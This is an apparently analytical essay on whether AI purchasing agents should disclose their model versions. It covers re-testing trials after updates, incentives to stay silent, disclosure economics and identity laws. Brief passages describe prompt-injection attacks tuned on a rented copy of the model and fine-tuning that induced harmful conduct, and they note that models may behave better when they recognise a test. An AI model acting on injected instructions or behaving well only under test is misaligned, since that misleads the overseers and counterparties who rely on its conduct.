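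- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Weeks of testing had found no problem with the line, but a broader test later showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April and explained them on 23 April. A hash of the weights would not have revealed any of them.

Providers also send some requests to a different model on purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced extra cybersecurity safeguards around GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. Requests that looked risky went to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* disclosed the rerouting, but at first only a test version of one program showed a notice when it happened. In a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user reported that the tool had become slower and felt different on 12 February. The user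 found the older model's name only by switching on the logs.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened and said it affected under 5% of sessions. But for requests about building advanced AI, Anthropic weakened the model's answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the methods included changing the prompt and slightly adjusting the weights. After protests, Anthropic said within two days that it would make these limits visible.

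The valve maker would not see any of these notices, though a chemistry filter could conceivably flag a quotation for chemical-plant valves. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* describes a feature that lets deployers automatically send flagged requests to another model. If Northgate turned this on, two models might negotiate the same order under one name.

### What to do with the next order

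A counterparty can prepare for changes before they happen and follow a fixed routine when they do.

1. **Record the declared version with every order**, along with the date, the prompt hash and whether the agent kept the deal. When Anthropic published the dates of its 2025 faults, a supplier with such records could have picked out the orders that the faults might have affected.
2. **Put an expiry date on declarations, and ask for a fresh one with each expensive order.** The flattering GPT-4o update was withdrawn so quickly that an agent with a weekly card could have gained and lost it between two cards.
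3. **When the version changes, pause or cap new orders that would be very costly if broken.** If sessions are tied to an approved list of components, as Barton and Qi Yuan propose, software can do this automatically.
4. **Re-test the agent**, with simulated orders if the deployer allows it and then with real orders of low value.
5. **Restore the old limits in steps** as the new version builds up a record.

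Suppose the customer orders standard valves every working day. As before, each order earns the valve maker 10 if the agent keeps the deal and costs it 30 if not. Every ten working days, the customer also orders valves made to its own design, which nobody else would buy. A special order earns the valve maker 100 if the agent keeps the deal and costs it 1,000 if not.

After an update, the valve maker accepts only standard orders until it has completed 20. If at most two fail, it accepts special orders again. An agent that honours 95% of its deals passes with probability

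0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ + 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189 = 0.924

The terms are the chances of no failures, one failure and two. For an agent that honours 70%, the same sum gives about 4%.

The valve maker doesn't need to stop the standard orders. Even if it thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is now unreliable, a standard order is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 on average. A special order is worth 45 with the reliable agent and −230 with the unreliable one, so the valve maker should accept one only if the chance that the agent has become unreliable is below 45 ÷ (45 + 230), or about 16%.

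This also suggests when to relax the limits. If at most one of the first ten orders fails, the chance that the agent is unreliable falls from 50% to 14%, which is just low enough to accept one special order at a time. If the agent passes the full 20-order test, that chance falls to 4%, and the valve maker can restore the full limits.

The trial is too short to distinguish agents with more similar rates of honouring deals. An agent that honours 85% of its deals passes 40% of the time, although a special order with it loses 65 on average. A deployer that knows the rule could also make its agent behave well for just the 20 orders, so the valve maker should keep counting after the trial. If the agent fails, the valve maker should ask for an explanation before starting another trial, because even a bad agent will eventually pass if it can keep trying.

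### Which changes should start a trial

Frequent trials burden honest deployers. Without the halfway step, each trial blocks two special orders. The table is based on 250 working days a year and an agent that honours 95% of its deals under every version.

| Changes a year | Working days under limits | Special orders missed, out of 25 | Chance of failing at least one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 8% |
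| 4 | 80 | 8 | 27% |
| 8 | 160 | 16 | 47% |
| 12 | 240 | 24 | 61% |

If an agent changed models as often as OpenAI repointed its `chat-latest` name in 2026, it would change about eight times a year. If prompt edits and bug fixes also triggered trials, the agent might never leave probation. Northgate would then have a reason to delay useful fixes or leave them off the card, and the valve maker's staff would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

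The 16% threshold helps here too. A change justifies blocking special orders only if it has at least that chance of making a reliable agent unreliable. The valve maker will have to estimate the chance, at first with little more than judgement to go on. A reasonable starting point would be:

| What changed | Response |
|---|---|
| The model, or the weights behind its name | Full trial |
| Prompt rules on bargaining, confirming or cancelling | Simulated orders that test those rules; a trial if the results get worse |
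| Other wording in the prompt | A short set of simulated orders |
| Reasoning level, numerical precision or sampling | Simulated orders under the new settings |
| Handling of memory | Check that the agent still knows the agreed terms |
| Tools | Check what the agent can now do; cap orders if its spending authority has grown |
| A temporary fault at the provider | Mark the orders from those dates; no trial once it is fixed |

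The valve maker should not let the deployer decide which changes are too small to test. OpenAI thought its GPT-4o update was subtle, and Anthropic was confident about a single line in a prompt after weeks of testing. Both were mistaken, though neither seems to have been hiding anything. Running a brief test after every change, and the full trial only for new models or after bad results, would guard against such mistakes without keeping agents under permanent limits.

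### Re-testing with simulated orders

Kaplan starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same version to see how much they differ by chance. If Northgate's old agent kept 96 of 100 simulated orders in one run and 93 in another, a score of 92 after an update would be no cause for alarm, but a score of 75 would.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested them for self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and willingness to comply with harmful requests. His method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points, much smaller than those the valve maker needs to detect. Most of the noise came from the models rather than from the AI that graded them, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. The questions must differ in more than wording. Kaplan counted six wordings of a question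 as one, and a supplier that rewords the same quotation six times should also count it once.

The changes also appeared in only some kinds of conduct, so a single overall score would have missed them. The valve maker should score the purchasing agent separately on each promise, such as confirming the address, keeping to an agreed price and staying within the spending limit.

Kaplan tested one model with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, its answers looked unaffected until more than three quarters of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, its conduct worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. If Northgate tested its agent with reasoning on and later turned it down to save money, conduct that the test had missed could emerge without any change to the weights. The test should therefore cover every reasoning level that Northgate might use. Kaplan induced the harm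 deliberately, however, and ordinary updates may have different effects.

The tester also needs to know which model answered. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 stepped in on roughly 8% of tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Testing through a different route can also give misleading results. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved badly almost twice as often through the programming interface as on the ChatGPT website. Simulated orders should go through the same software as real ones, but a model may still behave better if it recognises a test. Real orders of low value are slower but avoid most of that problem.

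### Notice and overlap periods

Advance notice lets the valve maker run simulated orders before the change. An overlap period, in which the deployer runs the old and new versions side by side, can avoid most of the losses from the real trial. The valve maker sends its 20 standard orders through the new version and keeps taking special orders from the old one. With an overlap of 20 working days, a reliable agent misses no special orders unless it fails the trial, and with ten days it misses one instead of two. Both versions need access to the same notes on past orders, or the new one may fail because it lacks the terms agreed under the old one.

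Northgate's notice could be short: "On 5 January, `nb-15` replaces `nb-14`. The model changes, but the prompt and tools stay the same. `nb-15` kept 95 of 100 simulated orders. You can continue to use `nb-14` until 2 February." The notice should also list known problems, as OpenAI promised to do for its updates after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o.

Deployers can offer an overlap only while their provider still serves the old model. In August 2026, DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, launched a new release of its V4-Pro model without changing the model names. On Thursday 10 September, it released V4.1-Flash, immediately redirected an older model's name to it, and said it would redirect V4-Pro requests there on Monday. In an email to customers, which lionkor (2026) posted in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, DeepSeek invited feedback from anyone comparing the two models. At one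 order a day, the valve maker could have completed only two of its 20 trial orders before the switch. Yotta Labs (2026) reports that DeepSeek changed its plan before the deadline, but a deployer could not have counted on that.

Some providers release changes gradually. Anthropic now promises to do this for Claude Code changes that might make the agent less capable. A gradual release limits the damage from a bad update, but a supplier could deal with the new version on Monday and the old one on Tuesday, and its records would mix the two. Northgate should keep each supplier on one version at a time and tell the supplier when that version will change.

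### Judging conduct and ignoring versions

The valve maker could instead ignore declared versions and impose limits whenever an agent's recent record gets worse. This would work for changes that no card reports, including the cheaper model that Northgate's engineer installed, a fault at the provider and an undeclared prompt edit, and also if an attacker had hijacked the agent. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach inside a computing centre, where software checks an agent's actions against its permitted limits and can suspend it. The valve maker has no such access and can judge only the messages and orders it receives.

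The drawback is that the valve maker learns from broken deals. If it applied the trial's rule all year and imposed limits after three failures in 20 orders, it would wrongly restrict more than 60% of reliable agents at least once a year. Requiring five failures would make false alarms rare. But an agent that now kept only 70% of its deals would take about 17 orders on average to reach its fifth failure, and the five broken deals would cost 150. On standard orders, the deals it kept would cover most of that loss. One broken special order would cost far more, and special orders are too rare for the valve maker to learn much from their record.

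Early signs can shorten the delay. After the overnight change, the valve maker saw the low opening offer and the missing address check before the agent broke any deal. A different bargaining style is a good reason to telephone Northgate before cutting metal for a special order, though it doesn't mean the agent is less reliable.

The two approaches work better together. The valve maker can normally require five failures in 20 orders before it imposes limits. For the first 20 orders after a declared change of model, it can lower that threshold to three and hold back special orders. If Northgate changes the model without declaring it and a special order arrives the next day, neither rule will help, so the valve maker should ask for a deposit on special orders whatever model the card lists.

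## Why providers and deployers hold back

Northgate has so far been willing to tell the valve maker which model its agent runs. Few real deployers do this, and those that don't rarely explain why. Outsiders can document what a company left out and sometimes what it said afterwards, but they usually have to infer the motive.

### Suppliers, costs and margins

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on another company's model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn intercepted the tool's traffic within hours and found an identifier containing `kimi-k2p5`. The identifier referred to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor soon confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said the company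 should have named Kimi from the start.

Cursor's omission and admission are on record, but its motive isn't. VentureBeat infers that Cursor wanted to look like a research company, an image its $29.3 billion valuation partly depended on, and that a Chinese supplier might have worried some customers. Both explanations are plausible, but Cursor may also have been careless, since a company determined to hide the name would probably have removed it from the identifier. Under Kimi K2.5's licence, products that earn more than $20 million a month must display the model's name prominently, so Cursor may not have been entitled to leave it out.

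Naming the base model would not have told a counterparty much about how Composer 2 behaves. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that, according to Cursor, only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from Kimi and the rest was Cursor's own training. A fixed name for the finished model would have let counterparties look up tests of it and notice changes, without revealing where it came from. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to withhold the base model than to withhold the version, although a buyer with rules about Chinese suppliers would still need to know the base. Cursor did not drop Kimi after the publicity, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the next release, Composer 2.5, as built on the same Kimi model.

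A deployer that rents its model may worry more about revealing its margins, because providers publish their prices. Suppose Northgate charges its customer $1 per order, and each order takes 50,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the model costs Northgate 22.5 cents per order. A customer who worked this out might ask for a lower fee.

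This motive is an inference too, and it justifies less secrecy than it seems to. The customer would have to guess the number of tokens and any discount, and Northgate could reveal the version to suppliers in confidence. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. The fact that an agent runs on Claude hardly meets that definition, since nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index use one of three model families. Details of a combination of fine-tuned models that took Northgate a year to build would meet it.

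### Freedom to change the model

A deployer that hasn't named its model can replace, compress or reroute it without explaining the change to anyone. Companies seldom give this as their reason for keeping quiet. OpenAI, for example, said it didn't announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be subtle. But the incentive is clear under the valve maker's trial policy, where Northgate's customer would lose 16 of its 25 special orders if eight model changes were declared in a year.

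Routing messages between models saves money. Suppose the agent sends 100,000 messages a month, and each costs 2 cents on a large model or 0.2 cents on a small one. Using the large model for everything costs $2,000 a month, while sending 80% of the messages to the small one brings the total down to $560. If disclosure meant fixing one model for all messages, Northgate would have to give up that saving or accept a weaker agent.

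The valve maker mainly needs to know which model makes and accepts offers. If those messages are among the 20% that already go to the large model, Northgate can name a fixed version for them, declare that other models handle the rest, and keep the whole saving. Urgent security fixes are harder, because advance notice could alert attackers to the flaw. Northgate can install the fix first and tell its suppliers the same day.

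Other deployers, such as HubSpot's customers, have no choice but silence until their platform tells them which model it has picked.

### Getting past the door

A better-documented reason for concealment is that websites refuse declared bots far more often than ordinary browsers. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and need not obey the instructions that sites publish for bots. Another developer, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past bot detection and browses "like a human".

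Websites also have commercial reasons to block agents. Flanagan points out that an agent can compare prices and complete a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. This benefits the user at the shop's expense, so the shop may block even an honest agent.

This is a strong reason to hide that a visitor is an agent, but a weak reason for the agent to hide its model once it has identified itself. The valve maker knows it is dealing with a purchasing agent and wants the order. Disclosing the version could still lead to a refusal if suppliers accepted only models they had tested, which would shut out agents built on a new model from a small provider. Accepting low-value orders from unfamiliar models would let those agents build a record.

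### Attackers and hard bargainers

An attacker who knows which model version a purchasing agent uses can rent the same model, try hundreds of hidden instructions on it and send the agent only the one that worked best. Hiding the version is pointless for a service that anyone can question freely, because tests such as IRIS can identify a model from its answers, but this common objection applies much less to a purchasing agent.

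However, the attacker may not need to identify the model. If most purchasing agents run on one of six versions, the attacker can prepare a message for each and send them in turn. If the versions are equally common, finding the right message takes 3.5 tries on average, so hiding the version delays the attack by two or three messages. But if Northgate's software blocks a sender after one suspicious message, the attacker has only a one-in-six chance of picking the right one. Hiding the version therefore gives very little protection unless the deployer also limits the number of attempts.

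The system prompt deserves more protection, such as a salted hash, because an attacker can't rent a copy of it.

A deployer may also fear that suppliers will bargain harder once they know its agent is weak. But the weaker agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* lost money even though nobody had disclosed their models, and a seller can find out whether an agent will reveal its budget just by asking it. Northgate would protect its customer better by keeping the price limit out of the model's prompt and having ordinary software reject any offer above that limit.

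### When a declaration turns out to be false

A supplier can hold Northgate to any statement it signs about its model. Suppose the agent places 10,000 orders a year, 1% go out under an outdated card, and the contract sets damages of $500 for each of those. Northgate would owe $50,000 a year because of information it could have left out. Its lawyers might well advise against disclosing the model, though this too is a guess about motive.

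*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) surveys research on related fears. A seller with good results today may keep them private because it expects worse ones later and doesn't want to have to publish those too. Sellers that must publish whatever they find may also test less. A drug company might run fewer studies of side effects, and Northgate might skip its hundred simulated orders.

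Northgate can reduce the risk without staying silent. If the software that installs the model also writes the card, the share of outdated cards might fall to 0.05%, and the bill to $2,500. The contract could also allow a day for corrections and limit damages to losses that the error caused. A blanket disclaimer would go too far. Edelman (2009) points out in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that the terms of the website certifier TRUSTe prohibited users from relying on its certifications. A supplier should give little weight to a declaration made on those terms.

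### Users' privacy

The privacy objection is stronger for people than for companies. The valve maker has to know its customer's legal name to send an invoice, so an identifier on the purchasing agent reveals little more. In Flanagan's example, a person's agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Several services might each see part of this, and a shared identifier would let them combine those parts.

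*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, describes how an agent's identifier could compromise a user's privacy even if it contains no name, though the paper records no actual abuses. The times in an incident report might reveal who the user is. A deployer's internal list linking identifiers to accounts could leak, or a government could demand it. Companies could follow a long-lived agent from site to site, much as they follow people with cookies, and then try to steer it towards their products. Services might also rank users by the information attached to their agents and unfairly turn some away.

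A model version reveals little about a customer by itself because many people share it, but combining it with other fields can identify someone. Suppose a shop has a million customers with agents. One in five uses a particular model version, one in fifty a particular deployer, and one in a hundred a particular set of tools. If these are independent, 40 customers match all three. A hash of a personal system prompt would probably match only one.

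Some would exempt personal agents from identifiers. To certify that an agent is safe, an issuer might have to inspect its instructions and memory, which could reveal the user's illnesses, travel and relationships. A central issuer would also give an authoritarian government a powerful tool for surveillance. On this view, businesses and public bodies should identify their agents, but individuals should be free to keep theirs private unless a court orders otherwise.

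This is a good argument against a compulsory central register, but a much weaker one against naming the model. A personal agent could state its model version in each transaction and use a new random identifier every time. The shop could then look up tests of that version without linking one purchase to the next. The user would give up the benefit of a good track record, which a business agent needs more. Chan and colleagues would in any case let agents without IDs keep using services. They add in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who.

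### Whose silence it is

Providers, deployers and users often want different things, so a deployer that stays silent may not be serving the user it claims to protect. In the table, only Moonshot's reaction to the Cursor story is documented. The other entries are inferred from each party's incentives.

| Choice | Provider | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the model | Gains publicity; Moonshot said it was proud that Cursor had built on Kimi | May look less original or face questions about its fee | Learns what they are paying for |
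| Changing it without notice | Can run its service more cheaply | Saves money, but suffers when its provider does the same | Gets fixes sooner, but may find that the agent behaves differently |
| Hiding a weak agent | Gains if customers would otherwise move to a rival's model | Keeps customers who might leave | Wants suppliers not to know, but needs to know themselves |
| Giving the agent a lasting identifier | Has little at stake | Builds a reputation | Can be tracked |

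The conflict over weak agents matters most. Northgate might say it hides the version from suppliers to protect the purchasing manager, but that wouldn't justify hiding it from the manager, who could pay for a better model.

### Why silence ought to collapse

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller able to prove its quality at no cost will do so, because buyers will otherwise assume the worst (summarised in Dranove and Jin). Applied to agents, this suggests that deployers will eventually disclose their models voluntarily.

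Suppose three model versions are equally common, and agents running them honour 95%, 85% and 80% of their deals. The valve maker still earns 10 from a kept deal and loses 30 on a broken one, so it gains an average of 8, 4 or 2 per order, depending on the version. For simplicity, assume competition forces suppliers to pass all of that value on as a discount. An agent that doesn't disclose its version gets the average discount for all such agents.

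| Versions still silent | Discount for a silent agent | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 85% and 80% | 4.67 | The 95% version, which would get 8 |
| 85% and 80% | 3 | The 85% version, which would get 4 |
| 80% | 2 | Nobody, because suppliers can now tell which version is silent |

At first, staying silent about the 85% version yields 4.67, while disclosing it yields 4. Once the best version is disclosed, disclosing the 85% version becomes the better choice. Economists call this process unravelling.

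Unravelling has not happened among AI agents, partly because outsiders can't yet verify most declarations, so a deployer of the 80% version could claim to run the 95% one. But unravelling can fail even when proof is available.

### When disclosure costs something

Suppose proving the version costs 1.5 per order in audits, legal review and lost secrecy. A company with the 95% version still discloses, because 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 is more than it could get by staying silent. A company with the 85% version would get only 2.5 by disclosing, so it stays silent, like a company with the 80% version, and gets 3. Any cost above 1 is enough to keep the company with the 85% version silent.

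Boyan Jovanovic found in 1982 that disclosure costs create such a threshold, and only sellers above it disclose. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes a similar model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, in which a manager releases information only if it is good enough to justify the cost. Deployers' concerns about secrecy, liability and privacy all act like these costs. An agent whose model version is undisclosed may therefore be a fairly good one whose deployer has more to lose than gain from disclosure.

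Jovanovic also showed that forcing everyone to disclose can be wasteful when cost is the only reason for silence. In the example, all three orders go ahead and the discounts total 14 whether or not everyone discloses. Universal disclosure would only redistribute the discounts, while raising the total cost of disclosure from 1.5 to 4.5. The result would differ if some versions honoured fewer than 75% of their deals, because disclosure would then stop orders on which the valve maker loses money.

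### When the deployer may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. He argued that they can do this because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

Suppose there are 30 deployers, ten for each version, and 18 of them (six for each version) don't know which version they run because a platform chooses it. Of the 12 who know, the four with the 95% version disclose it. If the other eight stay silent, the 26 silent agents are worth (18 × 4.67 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 2) ÷ 26 ≈ 4.15 on average. Deployers who know they run the 85% version would get only 4 by disclosing, so they stay silent, and so do those who know they run the 80% version. The six deployers who unknowingly run the 95% version lose out because their agents are valued at the average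 for all silent agents.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that unravelling breaks down when listeners are unsure how much the speaker knows. If platforms reported the model version with every answer, deployers could no longer claim not to know it, and suppliers could fairly draw harsher conclusions when deployers didn't disclose it.

Paying a certifier to assess a version's quality may help less than hoped. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-maximising certifier tests only some sellers, which leaves the rest in the position Dye described. A regulator seeking the most transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers took. For agents, a cheap check of whether a version honours at least 75% of its deals might inform suppliers better than a detailed audit that few deployers buy.

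### When nobody assumes the worst

Unravelling also depends on how suppliers interpret silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, held private information and could choose to reveal it to another, the receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who withheld more expected receivers to be more trusting, and those expectations were accurate on average.

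If the valve maker made the same mistake, it would keep offering silent agents the original average of 4.67. The 85% and 80% versions would both stay silent, though their orders are worth only 3 on average, so the valve maker would lose an average of 1.67 on each order. It might not notice for a long time, because it learns how reliable an agent is only as individual deals break. The valve maker's software could lower the offer to silent agents automatically, but it would be wrong to assume the worst while many deployers don't know their version. The right discount depends on how many of the silent agents' deployers could have disclosed it. Agent cards have no standard field for the model, so a card that doesn't name one is only weak evidence about the agent or its deployer.

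Dranove and Jin also list among the conditions for unravelling that products differ along a single scale of quality, but model versions differ in several ways. A version that honours 95% of its deals might also reveal its customer's budget to sellers. In the first round of the example, naming that version would gain the customer 3.33 in better terms for reliability, but if sellers then extracted 5 more by exploiting the leak, its deployer would stay silent. Companies can also be reluctant to disclose information that would hurt their whole industry. Cigarette makers, for example, were reluctant to disclose long-term harm even when their own brand was less harmful than others. Providers might be as reluctant to publish how often agents break deals.

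### What happened to website seals

Voluntary certificates can mislead buyers. TRUSTe let certified websites display a seal, and Edelman used automated tests for junk mail, spyware and scams to compare these sites with other popular ones.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

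The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A buyer who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it displayed the seal. The difference remained after Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address.

The finding has weaknesses. The tests came from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman, and they covered conduct that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But turning away 12% doesn't show that the other 88% were better than sites that never applied. Most visitors probably took the seal as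 a sign of a decent business, so the mismatch between the tests and the rules is also a flaw in the seal.

TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' descriptions of themselves and charged them for their certificates. It reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. The founding sites were respectable, which gave the seal a reputation that later members could exploit. When Edelman tested sites that had been members in 1998, he found none that was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the January 2006 members were. He suggests that such a seal can survive because some users are slow to learn that it means little.

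A "model disclosed" badge for agents could have the same result if nobody checked the declarations. Suppose the badge costs 1 per order and suppliers believe it. A deployer running the 80% version with no record could claim to run the 95% version and raise its discount from 4.67 to 8. An honest deployer whose suppliers already know its agent is reliable gets 8 without the badge, so it has no reason to pay for one.

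BBBOnLine, a rival seal, examined applicants more closely, and only three of the 287 members (1%) in Edelman's comparison were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the difference from the general rate of 2.5% could be chance. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman looked, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. A badge for agents would have to check far more applicants, and check them again whenever a model changed, so it would need automatic evidence such as hardware reports or re-runs of logged orders. Its operator should also publish how many applicants it rejects, how many badges it withdraws and what it does about complaints. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and did not require any member to change anything as a result.

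## Who can require or reward disclosure

Voluntary seals did little for websites, so disclosure of the model version probably depends on someone who can require or reward it. Governments, standards bodies, payment networks and large online shops can all do this to some extent. Their current rules mostly cover whether the other side is an AI or which company is responsible for it.

### Laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of an AI system, meaning whoever puts it on the market, to ensure that people dealing directly with the system know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. For the purchasing agent, the provider would be Northgate, the deployer. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. If the agent emails the valve maker's sales staff, Northgate must let them know that it is an AI. If it writes only to the valve maker's sales agent,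 no person is involved and the duty doesn't apply. Northgate doesn't have to name the model in either case.

The Act also requires companies that make general-purpose models to give businesses building on them up-to-date documentation of what the models can and can't do. That duty began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Anthropic must therefore give Northgate information about Claude, but Northgate doesn't have to pass any of it on. A legislator could extend the duty to deployers with fairly little extra work for them, since most already know which model name they request. Platforms that choose a model automatically would first have to tell the deployer which one they chose.

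Rules elsewhere don't require disclosure of the model version either. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated files to carry the name or code of the service that produced them.

The US government is still working out how to identify its own AI agents. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said the community had no unified identity system across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). His office planned to start testing tools that autumn. PYMNTS likens the requirement to a digital birth certificate. But an agent's model can change after the identity is issued, so the valve maker would not have learned of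 the overnight update from an identity issued only once.

Liability could encourage disclosure even without a rule requiring it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts for you, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may work badly for AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility and liability. If courts held deployers responsible for losses whenever they couldn't show which version had placed an order, deployers would have a strong reason to keep records of the version used, but still little reason to show them to anyone before a dispute.

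### Standards bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can't compel Northgate to do anything, but companies often follow its guidance. In *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation.

The IETF's standards are also voluntary. Flanagan reports that two working groups held a joint session on identifying agents at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. One maintains OAuth, the standard behind many access tokens, and the other works on identity for software that runs across several systems. They discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or one running instance of it. Participants in an exploratory session considered how to trace actions that one agent delegates to another. Flanagan thinks perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent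 is to work out who is liable when something goes wrong.

Those two kinds of identity could easily both leave out the model version. If an identifier names the software, the standard has to specify whether replacing the model makes it new software. Otherwise, Northgate could change models and keep its identifier without breaking any rule.

### Payment and identity schemes

Payment networks have more leverage than standards bodies because they can decline a payment. Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes for agents in 2025. Other organisations are developing credentials that an agent could present to any seller.

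| Scheme | What a seller can learn |
|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa recognises the agent and that it has come to shop or pay |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | That a registered agent is paying with a customer's permission |
| Verifiable LEI | Which organisation sent the agent, what it may do and for how long |
| KYA-OS | Which agent is acting, who the human buyer is and whether the agent has permission |

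An LEI is a 20-character code that identifies a company in financial markets. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees these codes, has a digitally verifiable version. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF considers verifiable organisational identity critical to payments by agents. Such an identity would help the valve maker collect an unpaid bill.

Vouched, an identity company, donated KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System") to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group, in March 2026. The foundation's announcement, *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), describes three levels. The first uses existing login identifiers. The second adds revocable credentials that show what a person has allowed an agent to do. The third adds an audit log that nobody can alter, which would be a sensible place to record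 model changes. The announcement mentions early demonstrations but gives no figures on use.

None of the four lists the model version among the things a seller learns. A payment network has good reason to ask for it because it sees far more transactions than any seller. Suppose an update raises the share of disputed orders from 1% to 2%. The valve maker gets 250 orders a year from this customer, so it would expect five disputes instead of two or three and could easily attribute the increase to chance. A network that handled 10,000 payments from agents on the same version would see about 200 disputes instead of 100. It could then warn sellers or ask deployers to go back to the old version, but only if deployers had reported which version they were using.

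### Amazon and agents that don't identify themselves

Amazon has used its terms of service and the courts to try to make AI agents identify themselves. The terms require an agent to declare itself, for instance in its user-agent string, and restrict it to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that declares itself is easy for Amazon to block.

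Perplexity declined to use a string that would have identified the assistant in its Comet browser, and Amazon sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction because she found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even where Amazon's customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained, but the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and other organisations supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

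The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out its reasoning. The federal anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which the court read as meaning a person. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the customer accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. It stressed that it was not creating a legal regime for agents, and that Amazon could still enforce its terms as a contract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September.

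Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse can use passwords without seeing them, and it declined to remove Amazon from the service.

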